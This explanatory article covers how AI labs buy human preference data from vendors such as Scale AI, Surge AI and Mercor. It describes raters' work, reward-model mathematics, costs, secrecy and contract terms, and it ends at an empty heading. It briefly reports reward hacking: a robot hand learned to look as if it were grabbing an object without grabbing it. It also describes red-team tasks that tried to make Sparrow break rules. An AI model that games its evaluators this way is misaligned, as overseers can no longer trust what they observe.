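# Buying RLHF data through vendors: Scale AI, Surge AI, Remotasks and outsourced raters

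## How human preference data reach an AI lab

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to give answers that people are likely to prefer. People called raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions guide the chatbot's training. AI labs buy much of this human judgement from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The vendors hire and pay raters through worker platforms, websites that often have a different name from the vendor. A researcher's question about which of two answers people find more honest therefore passes through two or three organisations before raters answer it, and the researcher mostly gets back a table of choices.

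### One rating task

*AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes Anna, its name for a woman in Texas who answered a generic listing for online work. The listing led her to Remotasks, a worker platform. She passed an introductory exam and joined a Slack room of 1,500 people who were training something code-named Dolphin. She later discovered that Dolphin was Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind.

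One rater's job was to talk to the chatbot Sparrow all day. For each message she typed, Sparrow returned two responses, and she picked the better one and briefly explained why. She had to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and also check that Sparrow gave no medical or financial advice and did not talk about itself as if it were human. She still had to choose when both responses were what she called "absolutely, ridiculously wrong". In those cases she could write a better answer herself, which she did about half the time.

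*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind collected human judgements of its dialogue agent, Sparrow. Raters read an unfinished dialogue with several possible continuations and chose the best. When Sparrow could search the web, they saw four continuations, two written with search results and two without. Before choosing, raters also marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the evidence beside it supported the claim. In a separate task, a rater saw one rule, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had.

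Each comparison adds one record to what labs call preference data. Labs collect this data fairly late in training. Dzieza describes an earlier step in which other contractors write sample questions with good answers for the model to imitate, including polite refusals of requests for tips on committing crimes.

The work looks much the same in 2026, except that contractors may now be rating real users' conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that contractors read ChatGPT users' prompts to help OpenAI improve its models. They score the replies on several criteria, including whether ChatGPT flatters the user too much.

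### From choices to a score

A pile of choices cannot train a chatbot on its own, because the chatbot will go on to write answers that no rater has seen. Engineers therefore fit a reward model, which takes in a piece of text and puts out a number. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

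Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. The chance rises to 73 percent if A leads by one point, 88 percent if it leads by two, and 95 percent if it leads by three. Glaese and colleagues used a softmax, which also works for more than two options. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. With two answers, the chance of picking A is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the formula above.

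The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model (for Sparrow, it was DeepMind's Chinchilla with most of its layers frozen). It scores both answers in each recorded comparison, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the rater's choice. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. The lower the probability was, the more the scores change. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score new answers roughly as the raters would have ranked them.

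The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a pair of terrible answers produces a winner just as a pair of good ones does. Anna's complaint about choosing between two wrong responses therefore identifies a real flaw in the mathematics. Glaese and colleagues addressed this by letting raters flag comparisons in which every option was poor, and by pushing the scores of those options below zero.

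The finished reward model has two uses, reranking and reinforcement learning. Reranking is easier to set up. Sparrow, for example, wrote eight candidate answers and showed the user the one that scored highest. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model stops the chatbot from settling on one answer that happens to score well. The reward model's scores replace human ratings throughout this process.

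The formula uses only the texts and the raters' choices. It doesn't include the guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters what to judge, so the fitted model learns whatever influenced the choices. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 73 percent of the time. The fitted model will then give the longer answer a one-point bonus, and the chatbot will learn to write at length, whether or not any researcher wanted that.

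Random choices by careless raters weaken the preference signal but don't reverse it. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points. If a fifth of all choices are random, A's share falls to 82 percent and the gap to 1.5 points. If raters instead deliberately pick the worse answer in that fifth, A's share falls to 72 percent and the gap to about 0.9. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that one anonymous contractor, who has trained models for several firms, told 404 Media that they either choose at random or pick the worst output on purpose. Buying more data can partly correct for random noise, but it only teaches a shared habit, such as the preference for longer answers, more precisely.

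When Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow on preference scores alone, people liked its answers much more, but it broke DeepMind's rules more often. Even the final version, which was also trained on separate rule judgements, resisted attack poorly on a handful of rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. The researchers guessed that this was partly because search results often supported the offending answers, and partly because DeepMind had collected less data on sensitive rules to spare the raters. They also noted that many preference raters had never done the rule task and so "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses". That last explanation remains a hypothesis, but it is what one would expect from the formula, since the reward model learned only from the raters' choices and many of them had never practised applying the rules.

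Dzieza describes an older case from an early joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers wanted to train a simulated robot hand to grab an object. Because the raters judged what they could see, the hand learned to move between the object and their viewpoint and wiggle, so that it appeared to be grabbing the object.

### The companies in between

In its simplest form the chain runs from the lab to a vendor, from the vendor to its worker platform, and from the platform to the rater. Three reported cases show how it varies:

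- Google DeepMind → Scale AI → Remotasks → Anna (2023)
- Google → GlobalLogic → a rater of its chatbot Gemini (2024)
- OpenAI → Mercor → Crossing Hurdles → a rater on Project Lily (2026)

The recruiting firm Crossing Hurdles sits between Mercor and the raters, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's report. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a later investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a worker who clicked on a copywriting job from Crossing Hurdles and landed on Mercor's page, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her.

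A lab can avoid most of this by posting tasks itself on an open marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes these marketplaces, where anyone can post a task with a price attached, from dedicated labelling platforms. A researcher who posts there writes the instructions that workers read. A vendor recruits, trains and supervises workers, but it also adds people who pass messages along. Some of Anna's colleagues became reviewers and Slack administrators. Each tier knew only what the tier above had told it. In a first-person account that The Spinoff published in October 2025, a rater recalls a kind and approachable team lead who was only one level up and often knew no more than her team.

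The separate names are deliberate. When Dzieza investigated Remotasks in 2023, neither its website nor Scale's mentioned the other, and most of the raters he interviewed did not know that Scale owned it. Eleven weeks after his article, Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) confirmed the relationship and said that Scale had set up a separate platform to protect customer confidentiality. Scale's second platform, Outlier, dates from the same year, according to Nieman Lab. Dzieza also traced three platforms to Surge, but its chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny that they were Surge's. Later reporting, including a 2026 article by Bianet, treats DataAnnotation as Surge's without qualification, while Dzieza wrote that the other two "appear" to be.

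| Vendor | Names a rater may see | AI customers that reports name | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Remotasks, Outlier | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft (before Meta's 2025 investment) | Nieman Lab |
| Surge AI | DataAnnotation.tech, apparently Taskup.ai and Gethybrid.io | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic | Dzieza (2023) |
| Mercor | Mercor, Crossing Hurdles | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Dzieza (2026) |
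| GlobalLogic | GlobalLogic | Google | Casilli |
| Sama | Sama | OpenAI | Dzieza (2023) |

Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang founded in 2016, was for years the default vendor for AI labs buying human preference data. In 2025 Meta bought nearly half of the company, and several longtime customers, including rivals of Meta, stopped buying from it. In a July press release, Scale AI (2026) still said its data underpinned model development at many of the major labs, but it did not name them. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that in December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves the leading labs, although its revenue for the year should pass $1 billion, helped by software contracts with companies and government agencies.

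Surge AI specialises in language and feedback data and has no outside investors. Chen told Dzieza in 2023 that the company had 100,000 workers. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, an investor's profile from 2026, puts the number at more than a million and says that Surge has contracts with a majority of the most valuable labs. Surge's revenue in 2024 was above $1 billion, according to AI Engineer.

Mercor is the newest of the three and has grown fastest. Its founders started it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, then turned to training data when AI developers kept asking for professionals. Bianet reports annualized gross revenue of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. In November, investors valued it at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

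Vendors' headcounts are hard to compare. Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge claims a million people. Mercor counts about 30,000 who work in a given week, while the larger figures seem to include everyone registered. The size of a single project probably matters more to someone commissioning data. Dzieza found in 2026 that about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor, and some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that 404 Media reviewed. No research team can talk to that many people or read more than a small fraction of what they write.

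GlobalLogic is an engineering firm in the Hitachi group, and rating is one of its sidelines. The Guardian investigated its Gemini raters in September 2025. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints passages from that investigation in which one worker describes much the same task as Anna's, choosing between two responses to a prompt according to the guidelines. Yet Google told Engadget that raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" and serve, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work (*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). Raters cannot tell from the screen whether their choices will train a model or only grade one. Sama's work belongs to an earlier stage, in which workers classified text as toxic, rather than comparing responses, so that ChatGPT could learn to recognise it.

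Vendors now sell more than comparisons. By early 2025, Dzieza reports in *You Could Be Next*, people in the industry had begun to worry that models trained on this sort of grading were good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful. Labs responded by paying professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to one prompt must contain. People or models then grade answers against them. A rubric puts some of the judgement into words that a researcher can read, but the people who decide what it contains are still at the same end of the supply chain as the raters who compare answers.

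### What gets lost each way

Information is lost in both directions between researcher and rater. The researcher knows what the last model got wrong and which quality should win when two conflict, but the rater sees only the guidelines and a code name. The researcher in turn receives only the rater's choices, and doesn't learn about the rater's working conditions, questions or doubts, such as which instruction made no sense or which answers were too technical to judge.

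It is well documented that raters are told little about the customer or the purpose of their work. Managers at Mercor referred to the customer only as "the client", and one Mercor agreement allowed workers to describe their work only in broad generalities. Anna learned what she was working on by asking Sparrow, which pulled up a link to DeepMind's website. Another rater, on one of the platforms linked to Surge, was instructed to chat and score the replies by whatever criteria she liked, so she asked questions her seven-year-old had been wondering about. She told Dzieza that she had not worked out what the project was for. The lab may have wanted her unguided personal preferences, but she could not know that, so she could not tell whether she was doing the work well.

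Some of this secrecy has a purpose, since annotation tasks reveal a good deal about a system still in development, and a rater who knew which answer came from the new model might favour it. But a lab can hide where an answer came from and still tell raters what the comparison is meant to find out. Vendors often do not know the purpose either. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza in 2026 that labs "want to keep us in the dark", and that the vendor inevitably does the same to its workers. Sometimes the lab cannot tell the vendor because it has not yet decided what data it needs.

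Even less information passes from workers up to the lab. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria worked on a leading lab's project where team leads rarely answered requests to clarify faulty tasks or shifting guidelines, and some had set their Slack status to "No DMs!". In May 2023 a contract worker for Appen, another vendor, warned in a letter to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". At Mercor, one worker who feared being removed for slowness switched off the time-tracking software and finished tasks unpaid, so the recorded hours would have made the time limit look realistic to anyone higher up who checked them.

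Scale gives a more favorable account in its 2023 statement, which lists round-the-clock support teams, moderated discussion channels and an anonymous hotline. It also cites a survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers in which nearly three quarters rated their satisfaction at four or five out of five. There is no strong reason to doubt that these channels exist, but they lead to Scale. The statement mentions no route from them to the customer's researchers, who are the only people who can say what a confusing instruction was supposed to mean.

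DeepMind found a partial way round the problem. Geoffrey Irving, one of its research scientists, told Dzieza that the researchers met every week to rerate data themselves and discuss ambiguous cases. Once, four of them debated whether Sparrow had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice. They found that difficulty themselves, so nobody had to report it to them. Researchers can learn this way that a task is hard, but not how a tired rater on a deadline resolves it.

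A bare record of preferences doesn't show how long a rater spent on each choice, so the training formula gives a choice made after ten minutes of reading the same weight as one made at a glance.

### What the testimony can establish

Much of what outsiders know about raters and their work comes from journalism. For the 2023 article, Dzieza spoke to more than two dozen annotators, signed up for Remotasks himself, and interviewed Irving, Chen and former Scale employees. The 2026 article draws on more than 30 workers and on people who have managed data companies. Most workers in both articles asked for pseudonyms because they could lose their jobs for speaking to a reporter. Cox's reporting relies more on documents. The Project Lily story uses leaked documents, and *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) uses internal files and interviews with contractors.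 *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, sets out its methods, but its publishers have an obvious stake in the findings.

Raters' testimony is good evidence that a practice exists, and of what the raters saw, were told and did not know. It is stronger when raters at different vendors who don't know each other describe the same thing, as they do with code names and unanswered questions. It is stronger still when a document or the company confirms it, as Scale's statement did for Remotasks.

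Interviews with thirty workers cannot show how common any experience is. One vendor alone has 30,000 workers active each week, and people with a grievance are presumably readier to talk. Scale's survey has the opposite weakness, since the company ran it and gave no response rate. Raters also can't reveal much about the lab. In an interview about the 2023 article, Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, Dzieza explained that the tasks are often so small that workers cannot work out what they are training an AI to do. Even the customer's identity can be unclear. Dzieza inferred that one Kenyan rater had probably worked on ChatGPT because the instructions nearly matched OpenAI's. Raters also cannot observe how a choice affected the model, which requires the lab's own measurements or an experiment.

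## Deciding what to buy, from whom and on what terms

A researcher who wants to know which answers people find more honest can get that judgement in several forms, from the lab's own raters, a vendor or an open marketplace. These choices come before anyone writes a guideline, and they determine much of what the researcher can later learn about how the raters judged.

### Comparisons, expert ratings, rubrics and AI raters

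The basic product is the pairwise comparison that Anna made for Sparrow. People seem to agree more often when they compare two answers than when they score one. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) tested both methods with workers who judged how well vaccine messages were tailored. The workers agreed on 57.3 percent of comparisons and 44.2 percent of scores. Chance may explain part of the gap, since two people are less likely to pick the same option at random when a scale has more options.

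A buyer can ask raters to explain their choices, since a comparison alone shows only which answer they preferred. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters read pairs of research reports, chose one from each pair, and had to type the main reason for their choice. A researcher who reads fifty of these reasons will probably notice if half the raters are choosing reports for their length.

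The buyer also has to decide whether raters should apply a standard or follow their own taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instructed 3,603 raters in five countries to choose by their individual opinion. A lab that wants to measure honesty presumably wants a standard. The delivered table looks the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the choices alone which the raters thought they were doing.

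Expert ratings use the same format, but the lab pays for someone who can tell whether a legal memo is correct. Rubrics are a different product. *You Could Be Next* describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, an ideal response, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. One task took several hours. Other workers grade the rubrics, and others use them to grade chatbot answers.

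The move towards rubrics in 2025 and 2026 followed the example of software engineering, where models could improve by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy had no comparable test, and rubrics are an attempt to supply one. According to Contrary Research, Surge now markets a further step, reinforcement learning environments, as its biggest product. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and gets feedback on the result, though somebody still has to decide what counts as success.

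A rubric author's misunderstanding can affect more of the training data than a single rater's. In a simple scheme, an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a researcher wants honest answers, but the rubric author takes that to mean answers with a disclaimer and makes "warns the user that it may contain errors" one of five equally weighted criteria for a prompt. If the chatbot writes 1,000 answers to that prompt during training, every answer with a disclaimer gains 20 percentage points. If the same author writes 100 rubrics, the misunderstanding can turn up in all of them. A rater with the same wrong idea who makes 75 of 100,000 comparisons affects fewer than one record in a thousand.

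But a researcher can spot a bad criterion in a rubric and delete it in a minute, whereas finding the same problem in preference data takes a statistical analysis of many choices. Rubrics therefore give researchers more control than comparisons do, but only if someone on the team reads them before training starts.

Labs can also have an AI model make the comparisons. *TaP* (2025) tested this on 300 pairs of answers. Two people agreed with each other almost 80 percent of the time. A person and a model agreed at rates from close to 80 percent up to 90.33 percent, and two models consistently agreed more than 90 percent of the time. The paper concludes that the models' choices reliably reflect human preferences. That seems fair for those 300 pairs, but AI raters still depend on human judgment. Chatbots used as raters have usually learned from human preference data, a person writes their instructions,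 and they are tested against human choices. If the people in that test favour long answers, an AI rater that favours long answers will pass.

The high agreement between models is also less reassuring because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose three raters each pick the better answer 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single rater.

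AI-written rubrics also have human sources. The 16 raters who compared research reports supplied data for learning rubrics. The researchers deliberately gave them no fixed weights for the four qualities they were to consider, because they wanted to capture how people trade one quality against another. Any trade-offs a model learns from those data therefore reflect the judgments of these 16 people.

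### Prices, and a budget for 100,000 comparisons

People in the industry told Dzieza that in 2023 a basic comparison of the kind Anna made sold for about $1, and an expert rating could cost $50 or more. Specialised written examples sold for hundreds of dollars, and one engineer had paid up to $300 apiece for Socratic dialogues.

Later public figures are mostly wages rather than vendor prices. Surge, for example, has no public price list. The vendor for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* set rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on a rater's education and country. In August 2026 Surge's DataAnnotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists. Mercor paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos, then ended the project and offered the same job at $16. Contrary Research puts Surge's prices at 50 percent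 to ten times above its competitors', a range so wide that a buyer can conclude only that quotes will vary a lot.

The price also limits how long anyone can spend reading. Anna earned about $14 an hour. Even if she had received the whole dollar, it would have paid for only 4.3 minutes to write a message, read two responses, choose one and explain the choice. If the vendor had kept half, she would have had about two minutes.

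The table gives rough budgets for 100,000 comparisons. The rows for 2023 use Dzieza's prices. The other rows assume that general raters earn $30 an hour, specialists earn $100, and the vendor charges twice what it pays the raters. The times per comparison are guesses that a pilot should replace.

| What the lab buys | Price per rating | One rater per comparison | Three raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
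| Basic comparison, 2023 price | $1 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| General rater, 3 minutes | $3 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| General rater, 10 minutes | $10 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Expert rating, 2023 price | $50 | $5 million | $15 million |
| Specialist, 20 minutes | $67 | $6.7 million | $20 million |

Three raters per comparison is reasonable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, required three to five independent raters for each item and kept the three judgements that agreed most. It also removed items if any rater had marked neither response as valid. A buyer who discards a tenth of the items this way needs to buy about 111,000 to end up with 100,000.

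The budget should also include the researchers' own time. Rerating 1 percent of the comparisons at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Each rubric needs more of the researchers' time than a comparison does. If a specialist on $75 an hour spends four hours on a rubric, and the vendor again doubles the cost, it costs $600, as much as 60 ten-minute comparisons. A million dollars then buys about 1,700 rubrics, few enough for a small team to read them all.

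### The lab's own raters, a vendor or an open marketplace

A lab that hires its own raters can explain what it wants and answer their questions without an intermediary. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, went furthest with this approach. Its annotation team was the largest in the company until September 2025, when xAI laid off at least 500 people, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, citing Business Insider. xAI cut generalists and began hiring specialists.

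In the first months of 2026, xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians, then paused that hiring too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Days later it gave the team, which still had hundreds of experts, a new head from the satellite-internet service Starlink, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported. Hiring raters directly evidently did not give xAI a stable team.

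Cohere, a Canadian developer, hires raters directly but as independent contractors. *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* (2026) offers 45 Canadian dollars an hour, and *Data Annotation Specialist Simplified Chinese Mandarin* offers 30 an hour for at least 16 hours a week over 12 months. Cohere asks its safety raters to identify unclear guidelines and give feedback on recurring edge cases. The manager described in *Annotation Operations Lead* meets with raters daily and helps colleagues turn their data needs into projects, so one person is between the rater and the researcher. Because these are job advertisements, they can't show whether a rater's complaint ever changes a guideline.

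Cohere has also bought from at least three vendors. Appen supplied a vetted pool of 200 contributors for ratings, Scale AI sold it prompts with matching responses, and Surge AI presents it as a customer in a case study. Surge argues for a managed service on the grounds that engineers who organise labelling themselves often spend more than half their time building tools, recruiting and training people, answering questions and checking quality. Surge has an obvious interest in that figure, but these tasks do take time. One drawback of handing them to a vendor is that researchers also learn that a task is confusing by answering raters' questions.

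A lab that uses a vendor can still keep its own records of the raters' work. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a Kenyan worker for the outsourcing firm Sama says that she did all her work for Meta on Meta's own software, and that Meta's tracking system recorded everything from productivity to bathroom breaks. This is one person's account, and neither company replied to the reporter. If it is right, Meta had more detailed records of these outsourced raters than many labs have of theirs. But Meta had no lasting relationship with them. It ended the contract in April 2026, and Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant.

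Open marketplaces suit a researcher with a small budget and time to spare. The vaccine project used Amazon's Mechanical Turk and admitted only workers with the "masters" qualification, at least 2,500 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. After a first round it invited back the most accurate 8 percent, offered $100 bonuses to the top quarter, and sent workers feedback in direct messages. Its workers reached 73.2 percent agreement. The drawback of this selection is that the researchers' idea of accuracy also determined whose judgement stayed in the data.

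*Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes one dataset judged by 189 raters on the open platform Prolific, at about 225 items each, and another judged by roughly 1,000 raters through Scale, at about 75 items each. The Prolific raters each got about three times as much practice, and a researcher could conceivably get to know all 189 of them. But each supplied about 0.5 percent of the data, compared with 0.1 percent for a Scale rater, so one person's odd habits affected the data about five times as much.

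A buyer can also split the work between its own people and a vendor. The Polish project *PLLuM* (2025) drew about 40 percent of its raters from its own researchers and trained specialists, and hired the rest through a company chosen by competitive tender. Only staff with extra training at one partner institute handled prompts on controversial or toxic subjects. This is probably the best arrangement for most buyers, because the hardest items go to people the researchers can talk to.

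### Why labs demand secrecy

Labs have good reasons for confidentiality beyond hiding an unfinished model. A batch of rubrics shows what a lab thinks its model is bad at, and customers also hand over safety data and development plans, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. Confidentiality also protects users when raters read real users' conversations.

The vendors also work for competing labs. American data-labelling firms earn roughly $500 million a year from China's six biggest AI labs, and vendors can offer standardised datasets to several buyers, according to Forbes reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). A breach at Mercor in March 2026 briefly sent some contracts back towards Scale.

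A vendor that has promised confidentiality cannot supervise what thousands of remote workers say to their friends, so it limits what they know by using code names and separately branded platforms. Workers who discover who the customer is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Some are so worried about breaking the rules that they invent a second code name when they discuss a project online, such as "Poe" for a project called "Raven".

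When raters don't know what product they are rating for, the data gets worse. Suppose a rater sees two answers to a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller. One gives the figure with a short warning, and the other tells the user to ask a pharmacist. The first is better if the chatbot serves nurses, but the second may be better if it serves anonymous members of the public. A rater who asks who the users are may be asking what the product is, which the team lead either can't say or doesn't know. Each rater then guesses, and the reward model learns a mixture of the guesses. Raters who aren't allowed to describe the task can't easily settle such questions among themselves either.

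Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that raters' silence also gives labs pricing power, because raters who cannot prove what work they have done cannot ask for more money. A lab can have both motives for the same clause. But it could tell the raters in the painkiller example that "the users are adults asking about their own health, and no professional will check the answer", and a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

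### What SOMO found out about the vendors

In March 2026 SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that investigates multinational companies, published Silva's study of this market, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Silva used only public sources, such as media reports, union statements and company publications, to identify the firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together the five companies use at least 30 suppliers. Amazon appears to have 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour comes from poorer countries.

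Thirty is a minimum because the count leaves out undisclosed relationships. It also covers all kinds of data work, including labelling for self-driving cars, so it doesn't show how many of these firms sell preference data. SOMO campaigns for stricter regulation, which may have influenced its study, but the count is based on publicly available material.

The study's findings on working terms come mostly from other sources. Platform workers are typically independent contractors, paid per task and only if the client accepts the work. In 2024 Intercept Brasil found that one platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, has assessed four of the 30 firms, and all four scored below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage. Scale told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation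 was too subjective and that its own safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Appen said it had since introduced rates that also meet those minimums.

These terms matter to a researcher for reasons beyond fairness. A worker who loses the fee when a client rejects the work has a reason to guess what the client wants to see and little reason to report that an instruction makes no sense.

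Silva also shows how much influence a large customer has. A single client sometimes accounts for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. Google supplied about 30 percent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, and Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees. The year before, American raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. Still, the episode suggests that a customer of that size could have obtained almost any term it asked for, including better access to the raters.

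Buying through a cloud provider doesn't replace these checks. Amazon screens the labelling vendors in its marketplace for cybersecurity and confidentiality agreements, but Silva found no indication that it examines working conditions.

### When a competitor buys into the vendor

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence". Right after the announcement, OpenAI's finance chief said the company intended to keep working with Scale. Within days, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

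OpenAI said that it had begun winding down its work with Scale before Scale's deal with a rival, that Scale provided a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. Forbes had already reported the gradual withdrawal. The usual account is instead that OpenAI left because a rival had bought its supplier.

Google is the better example of supplier risk. It spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17 percent of Scale's revenue, and had set aside $200 million for 2025. After Meta invested in Scale, Google began talks with Scale's competitors about moving the work, according to Verdict. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*.

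Meta's shares carry no votes, and Scale insists that it is independent. Scale's finance chief said in CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) that it still did business with all its customers, although its website no longer listed OpenAI, Google or xAI. Contrary Research writes that all three ended their contracts, but Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale's frontier data team helps. Wang chairs Scale's board and is also Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The reporting describes fears that Meta would learn about its rivals' work but no case in which it did. A customer could still reasonably object to the arrangement.

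A lab that switches vendors may get different raters, even though Contrary Research calls the cost of switching low and is right about the contract. If a lab gets half its comparisons from one vendor and half from another, preferences may differ between the halves because different people are choosing. The lab can measure this by having both vendors rate the same 1,000 pairs, which would cost about $20,000 at $10 a rating. But workers often sign up with several platforms at once, so ratings from two vendors that look independent may come from the same person.

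### Terms to ask for

The contract has to require the vendor to disclose most of what a researcher will later want to know, because the vendor has little reason to share it afterwards. The lab should first ask for the name and country of every company between it and the raters, and for notice when one of those companies changes or a competitor buys a stake in one. Arends describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries and shell companies, some without a physical office. A lab that doesn't know these companies exist can't ask them how they explained the task to the raters.

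Each record should carry a rater identifier that stays the same across batches. It can be a random code, so the lab doesn't need to learn anyone's name. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether 500 strange choices came from 500 people or from one. Because its data linked each conversation to a rater, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* could report that its median rater completed 26 conversations and that a few completed far more.

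Time logs should show the minutes spent on each item, not just a weekly total. Vendors often have this data already. Mercor's monitoring software, for example, tracks work to the second. The logs will understate the real time if workers switch the software off to meet a target. That is a reason to request the logs before setting targets and to promise that nobody will lose work over a slow item.

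A pay floor should specify the hourly amount that reaches the rater and cover training and time spent reading instructions. For the floor to work, the contract also needs to let the vendor reprice the work if the lab changes its instructions partway through. These changes often make tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, and the vendor then cuts pay or pushes raters to hurry. With repricing, the lab pays for the extra work its revision creates, and raters keep their time for reading.

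Finally, raters should have a way to ask the researchers questions, and the contract should say that it stays open until the last batch. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* allowed questions during training, and the vaccine researchers used direct messages throughout. The lab can stay anonymous under either arrangement, because a researcher can answer under the project's code name. When Mercor restarted the Instagram project at lower pay, it removed the support and help rooms from Slack and disabled direct messages between workers, which left thousands of people with nobody to ask.

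Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, published guidelines for buyers of this work in 2022. They recommend paying every worker above the local living wage, running a pilot, choosing suitable workers, giving them tested instructions, and communicating with them clearly and regularly. The pay floor and the question channel follow from that advice, although a living wage is a stricter standard than the legal minimum that vendors tend to cite. The guidelines aim to protect workers, and their five recommendations don't include subcontractor disclosure, rater identifiers or time logs, which mainly let a researcher check the data.

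A small buyer will not get all of these terms just by asking, since a $1 million order is less than a thousandth of what Surge earned in 2024. The buyer's best chance is before signing, when several vendors are competing for the order and can each state in writing which terms they accept.

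## Writing the rating instructions and changing them

After signing with a vendor, a researcher has to turn an intention into instructions that hundreds or thousands of strangers can follow. Raters can't apply "Prefer honest answers" as written, because honesty depends on whether speakers believe what they say, and raters see only text. The researcher has to replace honesty in the guideline with something raters can see, such as correct facts or an admission of uncertainty.

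Those substitutes can favour different answers. Suppose a user asks for the height of an obscure mountain. Answer A gives 1,912 metres without qualification, while answer B gives about 1,900 metres and adds that the exact figure is uncertain. The rater looks it up and finds 1,912. A rater who takes honesty to mean accuracy picks A, but one who takes it to mean not claiming more than you know may well pick B, because a chatbot that gives an obscure height to the metre could easily be guessing.

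### From a definition to a habit

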